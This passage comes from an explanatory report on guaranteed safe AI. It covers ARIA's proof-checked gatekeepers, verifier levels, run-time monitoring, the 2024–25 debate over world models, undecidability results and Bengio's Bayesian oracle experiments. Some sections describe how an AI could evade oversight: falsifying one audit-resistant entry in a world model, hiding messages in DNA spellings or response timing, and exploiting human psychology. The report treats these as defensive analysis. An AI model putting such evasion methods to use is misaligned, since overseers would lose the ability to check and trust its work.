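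A limit such as 1 in 10,000 requires a probabilistic version. The function must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must never rise on average from one moment to the next. Its starting value is then an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so a starting value of 0.0001 or less meets the limit.

Checking is harder when the controller is a neural network, because its output has no simple formula. The checker may have to divide the possible states into many small regions and bound the network's output in each. In a call for software developers in February 2025, Dalrymple asked for a checker that could also handle barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. He also listed several other forms of certificate, because he wanted an AI to be able to use any valid argument it found.

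### Guaranteed Safe AI and its levels

ARIA's workflow belongs to a family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues called guaranteed safe AI in their May 2024 paper. At the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, Dalrymple, Bengio, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had realised how similar their plans were. The paper's definition sets three conditions. The specification must express the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should include too many possibilities rather than too few. This last condition is the hardest to confirm, because people can't check for effects they haven't thought of.

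The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The levels are not equivalent across components, so a level 5 world model does not correspond to a level 5 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' overall impressions | Improvised tests |
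| 2 | Machine-learned source of causal models, compared with models that people have made | Rules in ordinary language, as a black-box AI interprets them | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks define some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
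| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic search that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | – | Complete statement of what people want in every context | The same search, starting where failures are most likely |
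| 8 | – | – | A search with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including full proofs |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A language model that compares an agent's actions with written rules has a level 2 specification. ARIA aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4. The highest level uses no world model, which suits properties that don't depend on the surroundings, such as whether a program sorts a list correctly. Engineers could also mix levels in one system, for example by modeling a car's sensors very rigorously and using a weaker model for pedestrians.

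The paper also requires that the specification be possible to satisfy completely, unlike the rewards used in ordinary training. An agent that maximises an unlimited reward can always gain by pushing further, and may eventually do something its designers never intended. Once an agent has brought the risk below the specification's threshold of 1 in 10,000, it gains nothing by reducing the risk further.

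The verifier levels matter most for judging how ARIA's plan changed. The original thesis required sound upper limits on the probability of harm, which is level 9. In the revised version, Dalrymple also accepted levels 7 and 8 because he was unsure whether AI could find the necessary proofs. A "certificate" could now be the record of a randomised calculation. The checker would confirm that the calculation followed its rules and took its random numbers from a public source, so nobody could have picked convenient ones.

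Such a record proves much less at level 7. Suppose a calculation estimates the risk at 0.8 in 10,000. A level 7 method guarantees only that the estimate would approach the true value if the calculation ran forever, so when it stops, the true risk could still be 5 in 10,000. A level 8 method also limits the error in the estimate when the calculation stops. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reserves "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, so the revised plan allowed a gatekeeper without such guarantees.

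Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a way to limit the danger from a very capable proof-searching AI. Developers would train it only on mathematics and computer science, and let it act only by adding facts to a formal library. This training would teach it little about the outside world and give it no practice in persuading people. ARIA instead planned to adapt a frontier model, which would already have learned a great deal about both, and relied on the checker to make that knowledge harmless.

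### Watching for a mismatch with the world

The drone's certificate assumes that the wind's push never exceeds 0.4. Dalrymple's plan includes software that checks incoming data against the world model while the agent runs, especially the proof's assumptions. If the drone measures a push of 0.6, the proof no longer applies, even though the drone may still be on course. A backup controller can then take over before anything goes wrong.

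The backup needs its own safety case because it takes over when the main model has failed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a full set of rules for the scenarios in its model and a smaller core of safety rules for everything else. The backup relies on a separate world model that assumes less about the surroundings. It might assume only that the brakes work and that nearby vehicles obey the laws of motion.

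The authors also suggest giving an agent permission for a limited time. If the agent has not passed a new check by the end of the period, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. A shorter period makes verification easier and gives errors in the model less time to build up.

Monitoring works only if the mismatch shows up in the data before the harm occurs. A drone can measure the wind, but a chemical plant may have no sensor for a toxic by-product that nobody thought to model. In that case, every reading will match the model even while the plant is producing the by-product.

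### Choosing where to try it

Dalrymple organised the programme around three claims he wanted to disprove. The first was that nobody can write a formal safety specification for a system that acts in the real world. The second was that AI trained to satisfy such a specification could not compete economically. The third was that businesses would use mainstream AI anyway.

He wanted to answer the claim about competitiveness with a controller for an important complex system that performed better than uncertified ones, coped better with shocks, and had verified limits on its risk. The test could be run in simulation and would show whether training and proof could work together. However, a simulation built from the same world model as the proof cannot reveal what that model leaves out.

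The approach would have to be tested in real industries. In an August 2024 call for applications, Dalrymple offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, who would spend until March 2026 studying customers' needs and writing models and specifications by hand. They would arrange their problems from simple to hard so that other researchers in the programme could use them as benchmarks. Two to four teams would then receive roughly £8 million more to build working products. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of these products in practice by 2028.

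A suitable application had to come in versions of increasing size, have an existing method to compare with, and be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. The obstacle to using AI there had to be its unreliability. Teams also needed a plan for handling any bias in their data. The science had to be settled, good measurements had to be available, and predictions had to hold up despite small differences in starting conditions. Dalrymple wanted problems that were hard because they had "a lot of moving parts".

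Grid balancing was an obvious candidate. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion over 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money. Other candidates included railway signals, mobile phone networks, clinical trials and the bioreactors that produce vaccines.

These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they favor problems for which people already know how to write a good world model. Success on a grid would be evidence that AI can search for proofs and train verifiable controllers at a useful scale. It would be much weaker evidence that the approach would work for an agent that negotiates contracts or does original biology, where the science is unsettled and people's reactions matter.

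Dalrymple left verified software out of the call, although he thought it highly suitable for a simpler gatekeeper. A program's specification already contains most of the world model needed. But he believed AI researchers were already convinced that such work was possible and valuable, and ARIA's job was to change minds. One precedent was HACMS, a US defence research project that, according to TNW, produced an unhackable quadcopter. Dalrymple said that even this guarantee depended on assumptions about how an attacker could physically interfere with the machine.

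### Why states might agree to use it

A safe design achieves little if rivals go ahead with unsafe ones. Dalrymple hoped the programme would help persuade states and companies to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. For that to happen, he said, there had to be a feasible way to build such systems, and they had to eventually be able to defend humanity against rogue AIs. They had to reach that point in less than 15 years and deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value in the meantime.

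The figures come from a simple game between two players, each of which chooses verified AI or mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI and avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance that mainstream AI leads to catastrophe and a 0.6% chance that verified AI does. A player who loses to a mainstream rival gets 10% of the winner's value, but one who loses to a verified rival gets 99%, because the winner would share the benefits. If only one player chooses verified AI, that player has a 5% chance of winning.

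In his main scenario, verified AI yields 16.9% of mainstream AI's value for ten years, after which the restriction ends. With future gains discounted at 5.33% a year, this preserves about 66% of the total value. The payoffs to a player are then:

| | Rival chooses verified AI | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses verified AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

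The player does best by matching the rival's choice. Matching yields 0.66 rather than 0.51 if the rival chooses verified AI, and 0.28 rather than 0.08 if the rival chooses mainstream AI. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation and the race are both stable outcomes once both sides expect them. With these payoffs, a player should choose verified AI only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same.

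A longer wait would make cooperation less attractive. At 14 years and 5% of the value, cooperation has a payoff of 0.504, against 0.500 for breaking away. At 15 years and 5%, breaking away has the higher payoff. Dalrymple thought most people in 2024 expected something like 30 years and 3%, at which point both players would prefer an open race to an agreement. A successful programme might shift their expectations to 13 years and 6%, which is just enough to favour cooperation.

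The result is very sensitive to the 50% chance of catastrophe. Dalrymple derived that figure from a mathematical argument for the least confident assumption, not from evidence. In his main scenario, the same formulas make breaking away the better choice if the chance is below about 34%. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from an agreement but each does better by abandoning it. If the players were more patient and discounted the future at 1% a year, which Dalrymple also considers, the threshold would fall to about 9%. His strategy therefore depends on leaders believing that mainstream AI is very dangerous, as well as on the engineering.

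Rivals would also have to trust each other's compliance. Dalrymple wanted ARIA to publish its modelling language and proof checker openly, so that rivals could check one another's certificates. A state might even use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a valid certificate without revealing its AI system, though this would take considerable computation. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because they could verify each other's activities.

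But a certificate shows only that a particular system meets its specification. A state could show inspectors a certified system and run an uncertified one in another data centre, and the two-player game leaves out this kind of cheating. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes among its applications a data centre manager that enforces legal limits on computing power and keeps out unauthorised programs. Such a manager could make cheating harder, as long as states let inspectors find all their data centres.

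## 2024 to 2025: the dispute over whether the world can be modelled well enough

ARIA's plan requires world models good enough to support a proof. In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published an essay arguing that nobody could write such models for the dangers that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, made a similar argument in an October talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

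Both sides discuss machines that make DNA. A scientist enters a sequence of the four DNA letters, and the machine builds it. An AI agent doing medical research would use such a machine often, and could also use it to make part of a dangerous virus. A gatekeeper would approve or refuse each order. Dalrymple and colleagues had given the example of a system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

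### Limits instead of forecasts

Dickson's main objection is that a proof covers only what someone has written down. He points out that engineers verified the software on the Perseverance Mars lander but had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He thinks biology is much further out of reach, because scientists would have to simulate the whole body in molecular detail to predict what a new virus does to a person. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

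A simulation also has to start from the right state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on what human cells contain.

Ammann replies that a gatekeeper needs only a limit on what can happen, which takes much less knowledge than a forecast. Engineers may be able to show that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without knowing how hot it will get. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she wants a model to include too many possibilities rather than too few, which she calls a sound overapproximation. If an action is safe in every case the model allows, it is safe in reality, because reality is one of those cases.

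This works well on an electricity grid. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and now carries 55. Switching off a neighbouring line for repairs would add 30, and rising demand could add up to 10 more. The total cannot exceed 95, so the gatekeeper can approve the switch without knowing exactly what demand will be. If demand could add 20, the worst case would be 105, and the gatekeeper would refuse, perhaps unnecessarily, delaying the repairs until a night with lower demand.

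Ammann proposes a similar shortcut for DNA, which avoids simulating a body. A virus has to get into a cell to infect someone, so the gatekeeper would pair every protein that the virus's genes code for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair can let the virus in, it cannot infect people.

The shortcut replaces one very hard prediction with many smaller ones, and their errors add up. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and human cells display 5,000 kinds of protein, giving 50,000 pairs. If a cautious model raises a false alarm on one harmless pair in 10,000, independently each time, a harmless virus has a 99% chance of setting off at least one alarm. To wrongly refuse only 5% of harmless viruses, the model could raise a false alarm on only about one pair in a million, and it would also have to catch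 every real way into the cell.

The check also covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model of the proteins alone could miss them. A virus that destroyed wheat would pass, since it doesn't infect human cells.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" overapproximations are feasible. Anyone can write a sound model in which every DNA sequence might be dangerous, but a gatekeeper that used it would refuse every order. It is harder to write a sound model that lets the gatekeeper approve useful orders. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that verifying DNA as safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The figure is rhetorical, and AI may speed up that progress, but Ammann agrees that her scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

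Dickson also complained that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann answers that a guarantee can be a proven upper limit on a probability, as in ARIA's example specification. For DNA orders, that limit would have to be extremely low, because even at 1 in 10,000 per order, a million orders a year could include 100 harmful ones on average. An attacker could also keep submitting new sequences until one passed.

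Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI is a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker and a gatekeeper need different knowledge. For example, someone who wants to start an epidemic can copy a virus that already spreads, while the gatekeeper has to judge sequences that nobody has made. The AI's knowledge may also be in its weights, where people can't read it.

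They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people listed specific threats and examined each one directly.

Ammann's last defence is run-time monitoring, which ARIA's plan also includes. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That goes too far, since the guarantee depends on assumptions, some of which a monitor can check. Meters on a power grid may reveal an error within seconds, but with DNA the first sign may be a sick patient.

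Ammann is therefore more convincing about grids, where engineers know the equations and can measure most of the inputs, while Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are more convincing about unfamiliar DNA. Bengio and colleagues tried to deal with an uncertain model in another way, by weighing many models against the evidence.

### Defining harm

Even with a perfect model of biology, the gatekeeper would need a definition of harm. Ammann quotes the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who objected that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved" because nobody can fully measure their own uncertainty.

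In the DNA example, Dalrymple and colleagues want the gatekeeper to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept those that could improve health. Many sequences belong in both groups. The Covid virus enters human cells using its spike protein, so the gene for that protein would fail Ammann's check. Yet the main Covid vaccines work by getting the body to make this protein.

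Ammann knows that her check would refuse useful sequences, including some gene therapies. She proposes looking for an antibody that neutralises each suspicious protein, and refusing a sequence only if there is none. Clinics would make the antibodies when patients needed them, and a monitoring network would watch for the threats by sequencing DNA from the environment. This might let the vaccine gene through. But a sequence's safety would then depend on whether clinics could deliver an antibody faster than an outbreak could spread, so the world model would have to include clinics, supply chains and patients.

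Steve Omohundro, also commenting under Ammann's post, said that he and Max Tegmark had never meant for a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can make nothing else. That specification is far easier to write because it concerns only the machine. The board would still have to judge which sequences are harmful, and it can approve only those it has considered. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it by one letter. A research agent may need to try hundreds of them, but the machine could not make any variant the board had not yet approved.

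Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest the reverse, a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This would delay far less research, but it would not prevent the machine from making a new pathogen.

For engineered systems, Ammann's general answer is more convincing. She wants to specify only which states a particular system must stay out of, not everything people value. Grid engineers already have limits for voltage, frequency and the load on each line. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, where a collision is much easier to define than what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

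Ammann also suggests relying on a backup controller, as the simplex architecture does. This works for a power grid, but not for a virus, which nobody can recall once it has begun to spread.

The specification could also be learned from people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data may fit several specifications, and that people usually cannot read the learned result. They and Ammann point out that other approaches to AI safety also have to say what AI should avoid. A written specification at least gives outsiders something to criticise, but a proof can make a flawed one look more trustworthy than it is.

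### Refusing what nobody can prove safe

A different objection, from the theory of computation, applies even to systems people understand perfectly. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

Their proof builds on a result by Alan Turing. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no program can always tell which will happen. Now suppose someone had a program called Harm that always gave the right answer about whether another program was harmful. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program with two steps:

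1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. If T finishes, do something that harms people.

The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether T finishes on I, for any T and I. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

The argument rules out a gatekeeper that is right about every program, but not one that refuses any program without a proof of safety. Such a gatekeeper would refuse the two-step program unless someone proved that T runs forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, likewise accept that no procedure can sort arbitrary AI systems into aligned and unaligned ones. They argue that developers can still build aligned systems by combining operations already proved to be aligned.

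Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the programs in this way and thought it would be useless for a superintelligence. They say formal verification works for jobs such as train scheduling, but a machine that helped with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as its input. This may be true, but their theorem doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show how many useful programs lack a proof. A run-time gatekeeper may not have to analyse the agent's program, because whether it is safe to open a circuit breaker doesn't depend on the code of the agent that proposed it. The problem of analysing programs returns only when the agent asks to run software it has written.

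*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to AI that rewrites itself. It proves that no algorithm can always tell from a system's present safety whether its next change will keep it safe. The paper describes the option of having the system stop after every change until it has a new proof, but the wait would have no fixed limit.

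He also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need a supervisor of its own. This is a serious problem for a gatekeeper that relies on its own judgement, but not for a small proof checker, which doesn't need to understand the system that found the proof. Another of his theorems shows that if a verifier checks only a finite number of cases, as a test does, a system can always misbehave in a case it hasn't checked. The theorem doesn't apply to a barrier certificate like the drone's, which covers infinitely many cases.

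The reply to the undecidability argument therefore succeeds. But Gumbau Mezquita notes that an AI that must prove its actions safe will be unable to take some safe ones, because their proofs are too complex. Neither he nor Ammann measures how often this would happen. Even a low rate of refusal could be a problem for an agent that works in many steps. The table gives the chance that a safe plan is approved in full if the gatekeeper must approve every step and the agent has no alternative to a refused step.

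| Share of safe steps with a usable proof | 10-step plan | 20-step plan | 50-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

The calculation treats the steps as independent. In practice, an agent could often find another step that it can prove safe, and the shield in Seaquest did not reduce the agent's performance. But routine steps are usually the easiest to prove safe, so a gatekeeper would mostly refuse unusual steps, which may be the ones people wanted a very capable agent for.

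A refusal can also cause harm, whether on a power grid during a storm or in an epidemic. A machine limited to approved DNA sequences could not make a new vaccine until the board had met to approve its sequence.

### Auditing a model that an AI wrote

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications. He argued that if writing these required an AI far more capable than people, the help would come too late. Ammann expected AI to assist with modelling much as it already assists programmers, and cited early work on AI that writes world models as code. She didn't want to fully automate modelling, because an AI's mistakes or scheming could then affect the model. As in ARIA's plan, people would review whatever the AI suggested.

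A random audit that catches honest mistakes may miss deliberate falsification. Suppose a model has 50,000 entries and auditors check 1,000 at random. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the auditors will find about ten errors. But if an AI has falsified a single entry, they have only a 2% chance of finding it, and would have to check 47,500 entries to raise that chance to 95%. The AI could also choose an entry that matters greatly in one rare situation and hardly at all otherwise.

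If a grid model lists a line's capacity as 120 megawatts, auditors can at least look up the manufacturer's figure or inspect the line. For two proteins that nobody has studied together, they would have to run a laboratory experiment or trust a calculation, perhaps by another AI. A second AI would help only if it didn't share the first one's errors or aims.

Omissions are harder to find than false entries, because auditors read what is in the model. Ammann suggests having AI generate surprising consequences of a draft, so that people notice what is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether a machine-made model gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. That check would catch omissions of established science, but not of things scientists don't yet know.

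They also want theories that a computer can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. This would show that the readable version matches the formal one, but both could be wrong about the world. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a short entry in a survey of AI safety research, argues that people can check a written model instead of having to uncover knowledge hidden inside an AI. But they still have to solve the problem of "ontology", making sure that the model's terms correspond to the things people care about. An auditor may approve every equation about a variable called "infection" without noticing that the variable leaves out people who carry a virus but have no symptoms.

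None of the participants cites an experiment on how well people audit large models written by AI. Ammann's plan looks workable for a grid as long as experts check the most important entries against independent records. Human auditors would often have nothing independent to check a model of new biology against.

### From the proof to the machine and its users

Even a sound proof about a DNA machine would have to match the actual machine in the laboratory. Dickson asked how anyone could know that it did, since the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann answered that secure hardware could use cryptography to confirm that a certificate belongs to a particular system and that nobody has changed the system since. She accepted that the hardware itself would have to resist tampering. This could show which program is running, but not that every pump and valve works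 as assumed in the proof. It also would not affect older DNA machines without this hardware.

Measurements are another weak point. A gatekeeper for a power grid relies on meters, which can fail or be attacked, but their readings can be checked against one another. If the meters show 100 megawatts flowing into a junction and 85 flowing out, at least one reading is wrong. Biologists rarely have such a simple check on what is happening inside a cell.

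Human behaviour is harder still to account for in a proof. Ammann says the approach is best suited to problems that don't depend on what particular individuals do. Demand from millions of households switching on kettles averages out and is fairly predictable, but a single saboteur's actions are not. What happens after a DNA machine finishes an order depends on the person who collects it. If the model assumed that person might do anything, a very large share of orders would look dangerous.

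Ammann also considers AI systems that may be unsafe even to talk to, because they could exploit human psychology. One reader of her post asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of psychology. Her post describes a way to limit what the AI can communicate. The gatekeeper would accept an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Under a looser rule that let it choose among 1,024 acceptable answers, its choice could convey ten bits.

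This would severely restrict DNA design, for example. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, have several DNA spellings, so a typical protein of 300 amino acids can be spelled in more than 10^100 ways. An AI that designed a harmless protein could hide a long message in its choice of spelling. A fixed spelling rule would prevent this, but scientists often vary the spelling to make cells produce more of a protein. Another reader pointed out that an AI could also send signals by varying how long it took to answer.

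The reader who had asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks with a single provable answer, but nobody gave an estimate.

### How much the well-understood domains matter

By January 2025 the two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Like Dalrymple, Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood problems such as managing grids and supply chains, but she thinks it is unpromising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a broader set of safety methods. He complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. He acknowledges that the two answers often come from different people.

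Ammann answered that many narrow gatekeepers could together protect a great deal. If power grids, water supplies and the software that runs them were secure, a hostile AI would have fewer ways to cause a disaster. She was especially hopeful about software. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be valuable, but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda", though it could be part of one. Another reader replied that security matters for AI safety because a hostile state could steal a powerful model and misuse it.

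This argument supports building gatekeepers for infrastructure, but only as a way to reduce the damage an AI could do. An agent that cannot black out a secure grid might still design a virus, and the grid's gatekeeper would not check that design.

Ammann could cite formal methods already in use in aviation and on railways, but no highly capable AI agent working under the kind of gatekeeper she described. Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration prove him wrong. A defender thought this unfair, because the position paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects to test the idea.

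## 2024 to 2025: bounding harm when the right world model is unknown

The dispute over ARIA's plan was mostly about whether people could write one world model good enough to rely on. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody knows which model is right. They posted their paper on a "Bayesian oracle" in August 2024 and published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. Like Dalrymple's open agency draft, their method takes the worst case over many candidate models, but it counts only those still plausible given the evidence.

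They picture a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the highest estimate of harm from any member is always at least as high as the right one. Real theories differ in plausibility, so evidence is needed to determine which ones to keep considering.

### Weighing theories against the evidence

A theory, in this work, is one candidate world model. It gives a probability to anything the gatekeeper might observe, and to harm. Each theory has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence comes in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* favours simpler theories, for example those with shorter descriptions. The posterior is the theory's probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule gives it:

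posterior of a theory = prior × probability of the evidence under that theory, divided by the sum of the same product over all theories.

Suppose the grid agent again wants to switch off a power line, but nobody knows the condition of the neighbouring line that would take up its load. The chance of a blackout is 1% if the neighbouring line is sound, 2% if it is worn and 40% if it has a cracked insulator. These three theories start with equal priors, and the past month's sensor readings had a probability of 6% under the first, 3% under the second and 1% under the third. The posteriors are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

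The obvious estimate of the risk is the average, weighted by the posteriors:

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.052.

With a harm threshold of 10%, a gatekeeper that used this average would approve the action. That is reasonable for someone who trusts the priors, because about 5.2% of many such decisions would end in a blackout. But the agent is acting on one particular line, and if that line's insulator is cracked, the risk is 40%. Bengio and colleagues want a limit that holds for the true theory, whichever one that is.

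### When the data are independent

Bengio and colleagues' simpler result covers observations that are independent and come from a source that never changes, like rolls of the same die. For each theory, the gatekeeper multiplies the posterior by the estimated probability of harm, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.04, so it uses the 40% estimate and refuses. They prove that after enough data, the chosen estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

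The proof relies on an older theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob, which implies that with enough independent data the true theory's posterior overtakes every other theory's. Let p\* and h\* be the true theory's posterior and harm estimate, and let p and h be those of the theory with the largest product. Then

p\* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p\* × h\*.

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has a larger posterior than the true theory, and the right-hand inequality holds because no theory has a larger product than the chosen theory. Dividing by p\* gives h ≥ h\*.

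The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough, but it gives no way to tell when the gatekeeper has that much. Until then, the rule can fail. If the posteriors were 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the cracked insulator's product would be only 0.004, compared with 0.0066 for each of the others. The gatekeeper would then put the risk at 1% or 2%, even if the insulator really was cracked.

When events are rare, it takes a long time to gather enough evidence to tell theories apart. Suppose a power line trips on 1% of days, and a rival theory predicts 2%. On average, it takes about 1,500 days of records before the evidence favours the true theory by 100 to 1. A power grid also changes with the seasons, and an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues call their own assumption of independent data unrealistic.

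### When the data change

Their other result drops that assumption. A theory now gives probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so it can describe ageing equipment or the effects of the agent's earlier actions. The true theory may never have the highest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the true theory's prior is one third, for instance, there is at most a 15% chance that its posterior will ever drop below 5%.

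The reason is that evidence cannot, on average, raise the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. Suppose the true theory gives a meter a 50% chance of reading high, a rival gives it 90%, and both theories have a posterior of 0.5. The inverse is 2. A high reading lowers the true theory's posterior to 0.357, which makes the inverse 2.8. A low reading raises the posterior to 0.833, which makes the inverse 1.2. The two readings are equally likely under the true theory, so the average inverse is still 2.

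A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the chance were higher, an investor could make money on average by buying the share and selling it after a tenfold rise, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average.

The gatekeeper ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their posterior probabilities. A theory stays in the cautious set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes that theory's own posterior. The gatekeeper then takes the highest estimate of harm from any theory in the set.

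| Condition of the neighbouring line | Posterior | Running total | Posterior as share of running total | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 1% |
| Worn | 0.3 | 0.9 | 33% | 2% |
| Cracked insulator | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10% | 40% |

With α = 0.2, the set contains only the sound and worn lines, so the gatekeeper estimates the risk at 2% and approves. With the same evidence and 10% threshold, lowering α to 0.05 keeps the cracked insulator in the set, so the gatekeeper estimates the risk at 40% and refuses.

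The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's at every step and for every action. The reason is that, with that same probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above α. Because the running total cannot exceed 1, this keeps the true theory in the set, so the highest estimate cannot be lower than its own.

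With priors of one third, α = 0.05 gives a guarantee of just under 85% that the true world model is kept, while α = 0.2 gives one of just under 40%. The gatekeeper that approved the switch used α = 0.2, which allows a much larger chance of discarding the true model.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that doesn't use the ranking. It is the largest product of posterior and harm estimate, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For a 90% guarantee in the example, this is 0.04 ÷ 0.033, or 120%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. The ranking makes the bound much tighter, but the set is harder to compute than the posteriors alone.

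The probabilistic shields of 2018 took their model of the environment as given, whereas this method needs only a list of models that includes the right one. But the evidence can still mislead the gatekeeper permanently. Suppose the first reading had a 10% chance under the true theory and a 100% chance under its only rival, and both theories make the same predictions from then on. The odds of the true theory against its rival fall by a factor of ten and never recover.

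### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten features, which the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The theories are the 1,024 possible lists, all with the same prior probability.

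If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about 4.1, the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. The agent prefers arms that it expects to give high rewards, so its pursuit of reward conflicts with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit sometimes does. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the gatekeeper rejects every arm.

The experiment compared four gatekeepers over 10,000 episodes at several harm thresholds. The first used the largest product, the second used the cautious set, and the third used the average over the posterior. The fourth served as a benchmark and used the true theory, which no real gatekeeper could have.

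Even the benchmark gatekeeper had a high death rate when the threshold was 10%, because the threshold applies to each step separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of setting off an explosion. At low enough thresholds, the benchmark had almost no deaths. The gatekeeper that used the average had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the benchmark.

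The results for the cautious set depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the gatekeeper rarely rejected an arm and the agent often died. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at the 10% threshold early deaths eventually reduced it. With α close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the gatekeeper that used the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The largest-product rule was about as conservative as the cautious set with a low α, although the data here violated its assumption of independence.

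A separate test measured how often the cautious set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, so an operator who looked only at that rate would miss the most serious errors.

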